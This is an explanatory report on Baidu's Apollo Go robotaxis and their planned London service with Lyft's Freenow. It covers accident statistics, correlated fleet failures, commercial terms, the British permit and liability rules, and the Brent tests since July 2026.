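Little public information is available about Apollo Go's other accidents. In August 2025, one of its cars fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. Reuters reported no injuries. The Baidu page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the Wuhan failure and an alleged collision between a Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian.

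Other companies have had accidents too. A Pony.ai car caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025, but no one was hurt. In December 2025, a self-driving vehicle run by the company Hello was in an accident in Zhuzhou that reportedly sent two people to hospital, according to Hu, and local service stopped temporarily.

The known accidents are those that reached the news or a volunteer database, usually because somebody filmed them or the circumstances were strange, such as a car ending up in a pit. A low-speed collision at a junction would probably go unreported. This probably helps explain why only a handful of accidents are known for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of kilometres.

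### What Baidu's safety figures count

Baidu describes Apollo Go's safety record as "outstanding" in its quarterly results. When it presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, it reported one accident with an airbag deployment for every 12 million km or more of driverless travel, according to AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings*, a summary for investors. The cars had driven about 190 million km without a driver by then. If the rate covers all of that distance, it implies at most about 16 such accidents.

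Airbag deployments are a reasonable thing to count because they leave a company little room to dispute a crash and normally require a fairly hard impact. But a car can knock down a pedestrian or cyclist without setting off an airbag. A car that stops suddenly and is hit from behind, the kind of collision the Wuhan failure caused, may not set one off either. AlphaSense's summary doesn't specify whether Baidu counts airbags in the other vehicle.

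Li made a broader claim at a business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, saying that robotaxis were roughly 10 times safer than human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). The article gives no data or method behind the number, which also depends on which human drivers he meant. An average for all drivers includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast country roads, whereas Apollo Go chooses where its cars operate. A fairer comparison would use sober taxi drivers on the same streets. How much driving it takes to prove such a difference is a separate problem, which the tests in Brent also face.

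No outside body appears to check these figures. Baidu says in its results that the operating data on distances and rides come from its internal records and are unaudited, and it adds in the November version that actual results "may differ materially". It doesn't publish a total for accidents.

Outside researchers have more crash data in the United States. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and it publishes data on individual crashes. Researchers can see roughly when and where a crash happened, what the car collided with, how badly anyone was hurt and, unless the company has withheld it, a short description. They can then exclude crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, or look only at those with injuries.

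The American crash data don't include the total distance each fleet has driven, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the distance from the companies. Baidu publishes the distance Apollo Go has driven, but its results don't list crashes. British officials who wanted to know how often the cars injured people in Wuhan or Shenzhen would have to ask Baidu or the Chinese authorities.

### How one fault can stop many cars

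Even complete crash data would not have shown most of what went wrong in Wuhan. A rate per kilometre counts accidents as separate events, each involving one car. That works for human drivers, because one driver falling ill doesn't make others across the city crash. But robotaxis in a fleet share software, maps, a cloud platform and remote staff. If one of these fails, or if somebody sends all the cars a bad instruction, they can go wrong at the same moment.

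In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car gets stuck on average once in 1,000 days. If the causes are unrelated, such as a dirty sensor or a flat battery, about one car gets stuck per day and hardly ever more than five, so a small recovery team can cope. If the only fault is a central one that stops every car at once on one day in 1,000, the average number of stoppages per car and per kilometre is the same, but all 1,000 cars are left standing in the road on the same day.

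The backup systems inside the RT6 are little help against a fault at the company's end. Its two 5G links both connect to that company, and a second set of brakes can't keep the car moving once it has received an order to stop.

The response also gets worse, because remote staff and rescue crews are set up to handle the usual small number of problems. When a hundred cars stop within minutes, passengers in all of them may press the SOS button at once. This would explain why some callers in Wuhan got through in seconds and others not at all, although Baidu has not confirmed it. Stopped cars also delay the crews coming to move them.

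When a single robotaxi can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street, stopping with its hazard lights on is often the safest choice. Stopping is much more dangerous on an elevated highway at night, and when dozens of cars stop at once they can block roads that ambulances need. Hu compares one broken robotaxi to a product problem, and a hundred of them in traffic to an infrastructure failure.

Waymo has the same weakness. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put the traffic lights out, and Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic. The trigger in Wuhan seems to have been inside the company, but in both cases many cars reacted to the same event in the same way. The number of cars affected tends to rise with the size of the fleet. In Brent, where there are about two dozen cars with a safety operator in each, a central fault would cause a few minutes of disruption until the operators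 drove the cars away. The same fault in a driverless fleet the size of Wuhan's would leave Baidu's remote staff and the police to clear the roads.

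## What Lyft and Baidu promised, August 2025 to June 2026

Lyft entered the European taxi market by buying Freenow from the German carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Freenow began in 2009 as a Hamburg start-up called MyTaxi, according to electrive's *Freenow by Lyft will Robotaxis nach Hamburg bringen* (2026). The companies agreed on a price of 175 million euros, about $199 million, in April 2025, and Lyft called the purchase its "most significant expansion outside North America", Fortune (2025) reported. Lyft completed the purchase at the end of July.

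Lyft expected Freenow to add about 1 billion euros a year to its gross bookings, the total that customers pay, including the drivers' share. Lyft bought Freenow for less than a fifth of that amount, though a taxi app keeps only a small part of each fare. In August Lyft's finance chief, Erin Brewer, told analysts that Freenow's bookings were running "a little bit lighter" than the announced figure. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), she also expected Freenow to barely affect Lyft's operating profit for the rest of the year.

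Lyft had other reasons to buy Freenow besides robotaxis. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, said on the same call that about half of Europe's taxi trade still relied on street hails and phone calls, which left plenty of room for an app to grow. People had also opened the Lyft app in Europe 4.6 million times in two years, expecting a ride that Lyft couldn't offer. Risher thought regulators would limit the spread of robotaxis more than technology or the weather would, and Freenow already knew the regulators because taxis are a regulated trade.

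Lyft plans to start moving European customers from the Freenow app to the Lyft app in the first quarter of 2027 and to run both for a while, according to an interview in Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec Freenow*, from November 2026. Londoners who book an RT6 in 2027 may therefore use the Lyft app.

### The agreements of August and December 2025

On 4 August 2025, days after the purchase, Lyft and Baidu announced that they would bring the RT6 to Britain and Germany in 2026 if regulators approved. They planned to have thousands of cars across Europe in the following years. Baidu described Lyft as its first European ride-hailing partner.

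The companies didn't specify whether these "initial deployments" meant tests or a service for the public. Risher's answer to an analyst that week suggested a service. He said the authorities first had to certify the car for European roads. Lyft and Baidu would then test the technology with a person at the wheel, carry passengers for free and finally charge them. The process would take time, he said, but Lyft should be "operating in two markets" in 2026.

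He also guessed that each new country would take about 80 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 20 months, the second would take 16 and the third about 13. He gave no data for this, and he acknowledged that Britain and Germany drive on different sides of the road. By December 2026 the cars in Brent still had a person at the wheel.

The two companies signed a "definitive agreement" for London on the weekend of 20–21 December 2025. The term normally means the binding contract that follows an outline deal. *Lyft partners with China's Baidu to trial robotaxis in London* (Moran, 2025) reproduces Risher's LinkedIn announcement, in which he said Lyft would start testing "dozens of vehicles in 2026 pending regulatory approval" and then increase the number to hundreds.

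This was more cautious than the August announcement because it promised only tests for 2026. Dataconomy's *Uber and Lyft to launch Baidu robotaxis in London in 2026* (2025) noted that Risher gave no date for a commercial launch. He described the trips he had in mind, including late-night journeys home, commutes across town and rides to Heathrow. The airport is several miles outside Brent, so the cars would need to operate in a much larger area than they are being tested in.

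Uber announced on the same day that it would also test Baidu's cars in London, with a tighter deadline of the first half of 2026, according to PhocusWire. In July 2025, a month before Lyft's deal, Uber and Baidu had agreed to put thousands of Apollo Go cars on Uber's app outside the United States and mainland China, according to *Lyft partners with Baidu to launch robotaxi services in Europe* (Gullapalli, 2025).

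In June 2026 Jeremy Bird, the Lyft executive in charge of global growth, told the news agency AFP that the cars had arrived in London. He said they still had to pass inspections but would be on the streets "in the coming weeks". Lyft hoped to start commercial operations before the end of the year, he said, with fares that would "probably start as pretty similar" to those for cars with drivers. The Star's *Lyft, Baidu to start testing robotaxis in London*, which carried the AFP report, added that the timetable depended on official approvals and on how Britain implemented its new rules for automated vehicles.

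### Which promises the companies kept

| Date | Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Lyft and Baidu: RT6 cars in Britain in 2026 | Tests since 28 July 2026, no public rides |
| 4 August 2025 | Lyft and Baidu: RT6 cars in Germany in 2026 | No start; Lyft now plans to use a Western partner in Hamburg |
| 4 August 2025 | Lyft and Baidu: thousands of cars across Europe in later years | About 24 cars in Brent in November |
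| 22 December 2025 | Lyft: tests in London with dozens of cars in 2026, hundreds later | Tests under way with about two dozen |
| 22 December 2025 | Uber: tests of Baidu cars in London in the first half of 2026 | Uber announced cars on the road on 28 July |
| June 2026 | Lyft: tests within weeks | Tests began the following month |
| June 2026 | Lyft: hope of a commercial launch in 2026 | Public rides planned for 2027 |

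Lyft kept its promise to start testing in London in 2026. Engadget's *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* reported that the tests had started and that Baidu had promised them the year before. Lyft's total of about 24 cars in November is barely enough to count as "dozens". Uber seems to have missed its deadline by four weeks.

In his interview, less than two months before the tests began, Bird said he hoped for a 2026 launch. By the time the tests began, the date had slipped to 2027, Fleetpoint's *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing* reported. The delay didn't break a commitment, since Bird had only expressed a hope, but Lyft must have known when he spoke that its cars had not yet driven themselves on a London street.

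British regulation probably explains part of the delay, but it can't explain all of it. Wayve and Uber began selling supervised rides in September, so a small service with safety drivers was legally possible in 2026. But Wayve had been driving in London for much longer than Baidu, which had only five months between its first test and the end of the year to learn the streets, carry passengers for free and win approval for paid rides.

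On an earnings call in August, Lyft (2026) listed "strong testing results in London" among its achievements. The tests had been running for a month at most. Risher didn't say how far the cars had driven or how often the safety operators had taken over, so investors can learn little from his remark about whether 2027 is realistic.

It is too early to judge the plan for thousands of cars because the companies never gave a year for it. Lyft has become less optimistic about the pace. In November its new finance chief, Michael Brous, told Reuters that robotaxis would take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. He blamed hardware, regulation, operational problems and a public backlash against AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

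### What happened to the German plan

The August 2025 agreement set the same date for Britain and Germany, but Lyft's German plan soon became vaguer. In January 2026 Freenow signed a memorandum of understanding with Hamburg, its home city, on bringing self-driving cars into the taxi trade. It covered safety standards, tests and the involvement of local taxi companies. The tests were to begin in Altona-West, Hamburg North and Bergedorf, where the cars could take people to and from public transport stops.

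This plan did not commit Lyft to using Baidu or the RT6. Lyft (2026) announced that it would choose suppliers of driving technology and vehicles "in the coming months". electrive noted that there was no timetable and that it was unclear whether Lyft would use Baidu's cars in Hamburg.

The city had still not settled its terms in the autumn. On 3 November Nahverkehr Hamburg's *Treffen mit Robotaxi-Anbietern* reported that the transport authority would meet eight companies the next day to discuss who could run driverless taxis there and under what conditions.

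Later that month Risher told business journalists in Hamburg that Lyft would start its German service there with a Western partner, which he didn't name. ecomento's *Lyft plant Robotaxi-Start in Deutschland, Hamburg soll den Anfang machen* (2026), which relies on a report in the trade magazine Automobilwoche, lists worries about data security as one reason Lyft is reluctant to use Chinese suppliers. Lyft has missed its date for Germany and, at least in Hamburg, dropped Baidu as its partner. Waymo is an obvious candidate to replace it, since it already works with Lyft in the United States and is preparing a service in Munich, but Lyft has not announced a choice.

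German law doesn't seem to have forced Lyft's switch. On 18 November Uber and Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, began carrying selected customers in Munich. The rides are free, run between fixed stops and have a safety attendant on board, according to cash.ch's *Robotaxis*, and the federal motor transport authority issued the permits. Uber had therefore put Chinese driving software on German roads with passengers in 2026, roughly what Lyft had promised to do with Baidu. The switch looks more like a judgement about what Hamburg and its customers would accept.

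### Why Lyft and Baidu need each other

Lyft does not develop its own driving system, so it needs other developers' robotaxis to offer any in its app. Offering them would also help it compete with companies such as Waymo, which plans to take bookings in London through its own app. Lyft may lose passengers who get used to that app.

In return, Lyft offers developers everything around the driving. Risher's list in August 2025 included customers, a marketplace that sets prices and matches cars with passengers, and support staff who deal with problems such as lost bags. He spent most time on fleet management, which he called "unsexy". It involves buying, charging, cleaning and repairing the cars and getting them back on the road before demand picks up. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive had done this for about ten years, and it had between 10,000 and 15,000 cars and some 28 depots in the United States.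 Lyft's drivers rented most of those cars, so Flexdrive's experience is more relevant to maintaining tyres and brakes than lidars.

In June 2026 Flexdrive also took over servicing Waymo's robotaxi fleet in Nashville, and in October Lyft opened a depot there that can handle hundreds of vehicles. This is the best evidence that Lyft can do its side of the London arrangement, although Lyft declined to say how large the Nashville fleet was or how much of the day the cars were in use.

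Lyft also argues that robotaxis bring new customers to the whole trade. In August 2025 Risher said that ride-hailing in American cities with robotaxis, such as San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, was growing five times as fast as in other top markets. A year later, an analyst asked him about Lyft's figure that rides had grown 20 per cent in the part of San Francisco where robotaxis operate. Risher replied that "proves" was probably too strong a word but that the number supported his theory.

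He was right to hesitate, because robotaxi companies choose big, wealthy cities with many people who like new technology, where ride-hailing might have grown quickly anyway. The industry growth figure may also include robotaxi rides, in which case a city could show strong growth while its human drivers got no more work. The San Francisco figure is better evidence for Lyft because it covers the company's own rides, but a rise in one city could have several causes.

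Baidu, by contrast, has a car and a driving system, but few people in Britain have heard of it, and it had no taxi customers or depots there. It also needs markets abroad because American restrictions keep its cars out of the United States. Working with Freenow is quicker than building a taxi business from nothing, and Risher said the company understood that Lyft had stronger relations with European regulators than Baidu did. Lyft would be the project's "face" to those regulators and run the cars day to day.

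By supplying Uber as well, Baidu can reach more customers and avoid depending on one app. Waymo is moving in the same direction. It works with Lyft in Nashville and plans to end Uber's exclusive rights in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, Sriram reported. The Baidu deal is less valuable to Lyft because Baidu also supplies Uber. If customers can get the same RT6 from Uber, Lyft has to compete on price, waiting time and service, and Uber can also offer Wayve's cars.

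### Who owns the cars and who gets the fares

Lyft intends to own its European robotaxis, at least at first. "We are gonna purchase those cars ourselves," Risher told analysts in August 2025, and ecomento reported the same plan in November 2026. The companies have not published what Lyft pays for each car or who owns the ones now in Brent.

The price of the cars is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the official Chinese price of 204,600 yuan each, a thousand RT6s would cost about 205 million yuan, or somewhat under $30 million. Lyft reported more than $1 billion in free cash flow for the 12 months to June 2026. The total cost would be higher, because the Chinese price excludes shipping, import duty, depots and perhaps conversion to right-hand drive.

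Lyft and Baidu have not disclosed how they will divide the fares either. When an analyst asked about the deal's economics, Risher said Lyft was "not gonna get super specific". The terms determine who loses money when the cars are empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi takes £200 in fares on a normal day and £100 on a quiet one. If Lyft pays Baidu a fixed £80 a day for the driving system, it has £120 left on the normal day but only £20 on the quiet one, from which it must pay for charging, cleaning and the car itself. If Baidu instead takes 40 per cent of the fares, Lyft still has £120 on the normal day but keeps £60 on the quiet one, because Baidu's cut falls to £40.

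Lyft's arrangement in Nashville is only a rough guide to London. According to Sriram, Lyft earns money there from Waymo rides booked in its app and gets a fee for each car it has ready for service. The fee gives Lyft some income even if few people want a ride. In London, where Lyft plans to own the cars, it would have to cover the cost of idle cars itself unless Baidu agreed to help.

Lyft doesn't want to carry that cost forever. It hopes taxi companies will buy self-driving cars over the next few years and offer them through its platform. In the long run, it imagines private owners sending out their own cars to earn money.

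## The British rules of 2024 to 2026: what a test needs and what a passenger service needs

Lyft and Baidu did not need a permit to start testing in Brent. British law lets a company test a self-driving car on any public road as long as the car is roadworthy and insured and a person with the right driving licence is ready to take control. Carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, however, requires several approvals from national agencies, and TfL can block it.

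### Why the Brent tests needed no permit

Ordinary traffic law covers the tests. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), a guide for companies that test automated vehicles, says that these companies need neither a permit nor a surety bond, which is a financial guarantee that a company will meet its obligations. Simon Connick (2026) confirmed this five weeks before the Brent tests began, in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the government's self-driving vehicle unit to the London Assembly. The law gives everyone a general permission to test, and no official has to approve a test like the one in Brent, so the London Assembly's transport committee was imprecise when it wrote in October that the government "gives permission" for tests.

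The cars still have to meet the normal standards for vehicles on British roads. Jeremy Bird of Lyft said in June that the RT6s had inspections to pass, and he probably meant the checks that any imported model must go through.

Legally, the safety operator is the driver, even while the software is steering. The operator must watch both the road and the car's systems and be able to step in without any warning from the car. If the operator works remotely, the company must satisfy itself that this is as safe as having a driver on board.

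The department also recommends preparation that the law doesn't require. Before the first drive, a company should write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that it can run the test without unreasonable risk. The safety case covers the cars, the roads, the operators' training and who is in charge. The company should also have already tested the software on the bench, in simulation and on a private track. The department would like companies to publish a shortened safety case and regular reports on how the test is going, which would give people in Brent much more information than a press release does.

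Safety operators should know the system's weaknesses and practise taking over from it. The department advises companies to limit operators' hours, monitor their attention and consider putting a second operator in the car. Operators should also look where a normal driver would, to avoid distracting other road users.

Each car should also carry a recorder that logs its speed, position, steering and braking at least ten times a second, along with what the sensors detect and whether a person or the software is in control. At 20 mph, a car moves about 90 centimetres between records. For a crash, the department suggests 50 records a second from 30 seconds before the impact to 15 seconds after, which cuts the gap to about 18 centimetres. If an RT6 hit a cyclist in Brent, investigators should be able to use these records to work out whether the operator had taken over, and when.

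Companies should tell the government's self-driving unit before they start testing, and talk early to the police, the other emergency services and the road authorities. In Brent, the road authorities are the council and TfL, which runs London's main roads. TfL (2025) says that testers "do not always need permission" from TfL, but encourages them to notify it and follow its guidance. A company that wants new signs or parking changes needs the agreement of whichever authority runs the road. If the council or TfL dislikes a test, it can suggest alternatives but cannot veto the test.

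The Code isn't binding, but courts may take it into account after a crash, so a company that had provided too little training could find it harder to defend itself. Following the Code doesn't guarantee immunity.

The government revised the Code on 24 June 2026, partly to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, according to the Code's web page, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Some of the 2023 wording may therefore have changed, but Connick gave the same basic conditions in his letter the day before the revision.

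A company that carries passengers during a test also has to comply with the licensing rules for passenger services, so Freenow can't turn the tests into a taxi service just by letting passengers in.

### The approvals for a driverless taxi

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to create a complete set of rules for self-driving vehicles, but the government doesn't plan to bring it fully into force until the second half of 2027. In the meantime, the government is running a pilot scheme for small services without safety drivers. Part 5 of the Act, which covers passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026 together with more detailed regulations. Applications opened on 22 May, according to *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), a government press release.

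Part 5 creates a permit for automated passenger services, called an APS permit. The permit specifies the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. Within those limits the law doesn't treat the car as a taxi, minicab or bus, so the car doesn't need a licensed minicab driver.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already monitors lorry and bus operators, issues APS permits on behalf of the transport secretary. It doesn't decide whether a car can drive itself. That is the job of the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicle models. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for applicants, describes how the approvals fit together. For an RT6 the route from Brent to a paid driverless ride would look like this:

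| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Test the car with a safety operator | Baidu and Freenow, within traffic law |
| Approve the model for British roads | VCA |
| Exempt the car from rules that assume a driver is present | VCA, on behalf of the transport secretary |
| List the car as able to drive itself safely | Transport secretary |
| Consent to the service in London | TfL |
| Grant the APS permit | DVSA, on behalf of the transport secretary |
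| Take the first paid booking | The permit holder, within the permit's conditions |

DVSA can assess the passenger service while VCA assesses the car. TfL has six weeks to answer a request for consent, but no other decision has a fixed deadline, so it is hard to estimate how long the whole process would take.

The RT6 will have to keep its steering wheel for now. The department warns that cars without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval, because vehicle approval rules don't yet allow for such designs.

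A driverless taxi needs the exemption, called a vehicle special order, because it breaks existing rules. For example, regulation 107 of the rules on vehicle construction and use forbids leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get the exemption, a company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and can do all the driving without anybody controlling or monitoring it.

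To check this, VCA audits how the company develops and manages its software, examines the evidence in the safety case, and then runs its own tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It also judges whether the company's simulations are credible. If Baidu relied on Apollo World for evidence, it would have to show that the simulated London was realistic enough for that purpose.

The rules on remote staff could force a bigger change, because the British pilot scheme limits remote assistance to advice, whereas Baidu's staff in Wuhan can drive a stuck car remotely. As written, the guidance appears to rule out Baidu's method, though an applicant may propose another way of meeting a requirement if it can show the result is equivalent. The company must also provide evidence about delays and mobile coverage, and explain what the car does when the connection fails.

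The cyber security checks cover the car and the company operating it. VCA uses United Nations rules on vehicle security and software updates, and the operator must assess itself against a framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. DVSA looks at insider risk, including which staff can control a car or override its safety systems. The unconfirmed report that Baidu engineers stopped cars in Wuhan without authorisation describes this kind of risk. Once the service is running, the company must tell VCA about important hardware or software changes before making them.

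For a passenger service, DVSA assesses the company's reputation, finances, care for disabled passengers and emergency plans. The plans should cover how fire crews can stop a car from moving, how to free trapped passengers and how people will get to their destination if the car can't take them. The agency can consider a company's experience abroad, so Baidu should expect questions about the passengers in Wuhan who couldn't get through on the SOS button.

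Different companies may hold the approvals. Given how Lyft and Baidu divide the work, Baidu might seek the exemption for the cars and Freenow the passenger permit. Freenow would then remain responsible for the whole service, including any part that Baidu ran.

### How TfL gives or refuses consent

An RT6 that customers book through an app resembles a minicab, so DVSA can't grant a permit for London without TfL's consent. DVSA also has to consult any emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. Brent Council could give its views in that consultation, but it couldn't block the permit.

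*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), government guidance for local authorities, explains the procedure. When DVSA is satisfied that an application can proceed, it asks TfL in writing for its consent, and TfL has six weeks to answer. If TfL doesn't reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law counts that as consent. A refusal with reasons ends the application. The Act contains no specific right of appeal, but a company could try to dispute the decision in other ways, such as through TfL's internal procedures.

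TfL can't attach conditions to its consent, such as a smaller fleet, so any bargaining has to happen before the formal request, while the company can still change its plans. Those talks have no time limit. This is presumably why Freenow and Lyft have already had long discussions with TfL, and it gives TfL more influence than a yes-or-no decision alone might.

A permit holder that wants to add vehicles needs TfL's consent again. Lyft's plan to go from dozens of cars to hundreds could therefore require several rounds of consent.

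The Act doesn't list the grounds on which TfL may refuse. The government suggests that authorities consider local transport policies, the number and type of vehicles, the service area and what the cars do between trips, such as driving around empty. TfL doesn't have to assess whether a car can drive itself safely, since the national agencies do that. But safety could still affect its decision through local policy, because London's official target is to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 2041.

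Connick said power was divided this way because the Law Commissions had found the existing licence categories a poor fit for cars without drivers, and because the government wanted the same safety standards and expertise to apply across the country. He said there were no plans to change the division, though the transport committee wants TfL to issue the permits.

TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide. Freenow was expecting it in late October 2026, but the London Assembly reported that month that TfL had given no date. It is unclear whether TfL has published it since. Without it, Freenow has to rely on its private discussions and on general statements such as TfL's 2025 paper. That paper lists five aims for self-driving services (road safety, efficient use of roads, accessibility, clean air and security) but doesn't specify how well a company has to do on each.

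Caroline Russell, who chairs the transport committee, said in August that she would not expect TfL to consent to full driverless operation "at this stage", because of open questions about passenger safeguarding. The committee only advises, but her view is a sign of the political pressure TfL would face if it consented quickly.

It is also unclear whether Freenow or Baidu has applied for a permit. The government's press release about the start of applications quoted Uber, Waymo and Wayve, but nobody from Lyft, Freenow or Baidu. In July techUK, a trade body for technology companies, referred to "pilot applications" before TfL without naming the applicants. However, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on 4 September that no operator had completed even the first stage of London's permit process. techUK may have meant informal proposals, or Uber and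 Wayve's request for minicab licences.

### How long a permit lasts and how a company can lose it

An APS permit can last up to five years, the same maximum as a minicab operator's licence. During the pilot, permits will last only about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Applicants don't pay a fee yet, which annoyed some people in the taxi trade, who pay for their licences.

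A company can apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, it would have to apply between the sixth and tenth months of the service, when it had relatively little experience to show. If the decision came late, the old permit would stay valid until the decision was made, up to the five-year limit.

DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw a permit if the company breaks a condition or made a false statement in its application, even by mistake. It can also do so if one car commits a serious traffic offence or repeats lesser ones, or if several cars commit the same lesser offence. The agency may also act if it reasonably believes that a car is unsafe, has seriously disrupted traffic or has unacceptably delayed an emergency crew. The government consulted on these grounds. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Automated passenger services permitting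 scheme*, Lightwood (2026) announced only one change to the final regulations, on sharing information with emergency services.

The rule about several cars committing the same offence suits robotaxis particularly well, because the cars in a fleet share their software. A company could also lose its permit over a failure like the one in Wuhan, even if nobody was hurt, because such a failure would count as serious disruption to traffic.

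Normally DVSA has to warn the permit holder and hear its case before suspending a permit. In an emergency it can suspend the permit immediately and hear objections afterwards. It also has to notify TfL and consider its views, but it doesn't need TfL's agreement. TfL can't suspend the permit itself, unlike the authority that issued it.

DVSA would also learn more about accidents than Baidu publishes about its Chinese services. A permit holder must report every collision, injury that needs medical attention, vehicle fire and near miss that could have led to serious harm within 24 hours of learning about it. It must also report less urgent problems, such as parking fines and cars that failed to reach a safe stop. DVSA also wants distance figures, including how far cars travel empty. It could use these and the collision reports to calculate an accident rate without relying on the company's summary.

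The public may see less. The law requires permit holders to publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. The department may share other data with researchers, local authorities or the public, but it has not promised to publish data on every crash.

### Who is responsible for a crash

If an RT6 hit a cyclist during the current tests, the safety operator would be responsible in the same way as any other driver, even if the software had been steering. This is because a car with a safety operator does not legally count as self-driving. The company that organised the test would also be responsible for its own failings, such as poor training or a faulty car.

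A driverless RT6 in the pilot scheme would come under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Once the transport secretary has listed a car as able to drive itself safely, its insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself. An injured cyclist could then claim from the insurer without having to show that a driver was careless. The passenger would have no responsibility for how the car behaved.

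During the pilot, however, the police and councils will deal with traffic offences in the normal way, and a penalty notice may go to the car's registered keeper. If Lyft buys its robotaxis, as it plans to, and registers them in its own name, it could be fined for a mistake by Baidu's software. The contract between the two companies would then determine who ultimately paid.

### The minicab route that Uber and Wayve took

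Uber and Wayve didn't need an APS permit for the paid rides they launched on 3 September. In August TfL had licensed up to 15 of their Ford Mustangs as private hire vehicles for a year, under the same system as any other minicab in London. Business Motoring's *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences* describes that system's "triple-lock", which requires the operator, driver and vehicle all to hold licences from the same authority.

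A TfL spokesperson said in LBC's *Fleet of London self-driving 'robotaxis' given minicab licences* that experts had assessed Wayve's modifications, including its six cameras, and found that they "do not compromise passenger safety". This judgement is narrower than the one VCA makes in the pilot scheme, because TfL accepted the car as a safe minicab with a driver at the wheel and did not certify that it could operate without one.

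The driver has to sit behind the wheel for the whole trip and remains legally responsible for the car. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* points out that insurers will still have new questions after a crash, such as whether the automated system was on, what its sensors detected and whether it had prompted the driver to take over.

Popa argues that the driver is there for legal rather than technical reasons. The licence does require a driver, but Uber and Wayve chose to apply for that licence. They could have sought a driverless permit from May onwards, but neither company had one when the rides began, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. They still have to convince the national agencies that the car is safe without a driver.

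Freenow could take the same route if TfL licensed the RT6s as private hire vehicles and Freenow put licensed minicab drivers in them. TfL might want to examine the RT6 closely because it is a Chinese model that is new to London, whereas the Mustang is an ordinary car with extra equipment. Lyft could then open its cars to the public in 2027, as it has said it will, without offering any driverless rides. It would still have to pay a driver for every car, so the service would show little about whether robotaxis can make money in London.

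A service with a safety driver could also run under an APS permit, because the Act covers trials that aim to develop self-driving vehicles as well as services whose cars already drive themselves. The safety driver would need a taxi or private hire licence, though not necessarily one from London, and TfL would have to consent to the service. The minicab route has the advantage that TfL has already used it.

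### What changes when the whole Act takes effect

The government intends to bring the rest of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Full authorisation will then replace the listing of cars under the 2018 law. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer or the manufacturer, will have to make sure the car keeps meeting the required standard. Baidu would most likely be that entity for the RT6.

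A car that travels with nobody responsible in the driving seat will also need a licensed operator to handle maintenance and problems during journeys. The Act calls this company a "no-user-in-charge operator". Freenow or another part of Lyft could fill this role, although one company may hold both positions. In the pilot, the permit holder and its partners share duties such as updating software and maintaining the cars. Under the full system, the law will divide these duties more clearly, and APS permits are likely to focus on passenger matters such as accessibility and punctuality.

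The government expects to bar these operators from carrying passengers without an APS permit, so the permit will in effect become compulsory for driverless taxis. TfL will keep its right to refuse consent unless the law changes. Companies will probably have to pay application fees by then, and a new civil penalty system will cover traffic offences by authorised cars.

The exact safety standard isn't settled. The government consulted until 9 September 2026 on a draft statement of safety principles. In its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), it promised a higher standard than that of the average human driver. That could be easier to meet than the pilot's standard of a competent and careful driver, since the average includes people who drive badly. How strict the standard is in practice will depend on its final wording and how VCA tests it.

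If Freenow got a pilot permit in the first half of 2027, a 12-month permit would run into 2028 and an 18-month permit could last almost to the end of that year. Freenow and Baidu could therefore start under the pilot rules and have to meet the full rules while the service was running. They could avoid that change by waiting for the full system, but the government has only given a target of the second half of 2027 for introducing it, and a delay of a few months would push the launch into 2028.

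## The tests in Brent since 28 July 2026 and what they can show

Baidu and Freenow have to show that a driverless RT6 drives safely in London before it can carry passengers there. They have been collecting evidence in Brent since 28 July 2026. They have announced the tests, talked to reporters and given a demonstration ride, but they haven't published how far the cars have driven in London, how often the safety operators have taken over or whether any car has hit something.

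### Two dozen cars in one borough

Lyft and Baidu each put out a press release on the first day, and much of the wording is identical. But Lyft wrote that the partners "will welcome public riders" from 2027, whereas Baidu (2026) called this a plan that was subject to regulators' approval. Neither release gives the number of cars. Engadget reported in July that there would be dozens. The November figure of about 24 comes from Eastern Eye and from UA.News' *London Mayor Khan calls for cap on robotaxis*, a summary of an article in The Guardian. The companies may have had all of these cars from the start or added them gradually.

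Brent offers a wide range of driving conditions for a single borough. Besides its residential streets, it contains Wembley Stadium (Juurikas, 2026, *Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis hit London streets with Freenow by Lyft*). On a quiet morning the companies can test how the cars pass between rows of parked vehicles, and on the day of a big match the cars could meet tens of thousands of pedestrians. The companies haven't said which streets the cars use or whether they avoid the stadium on match days.

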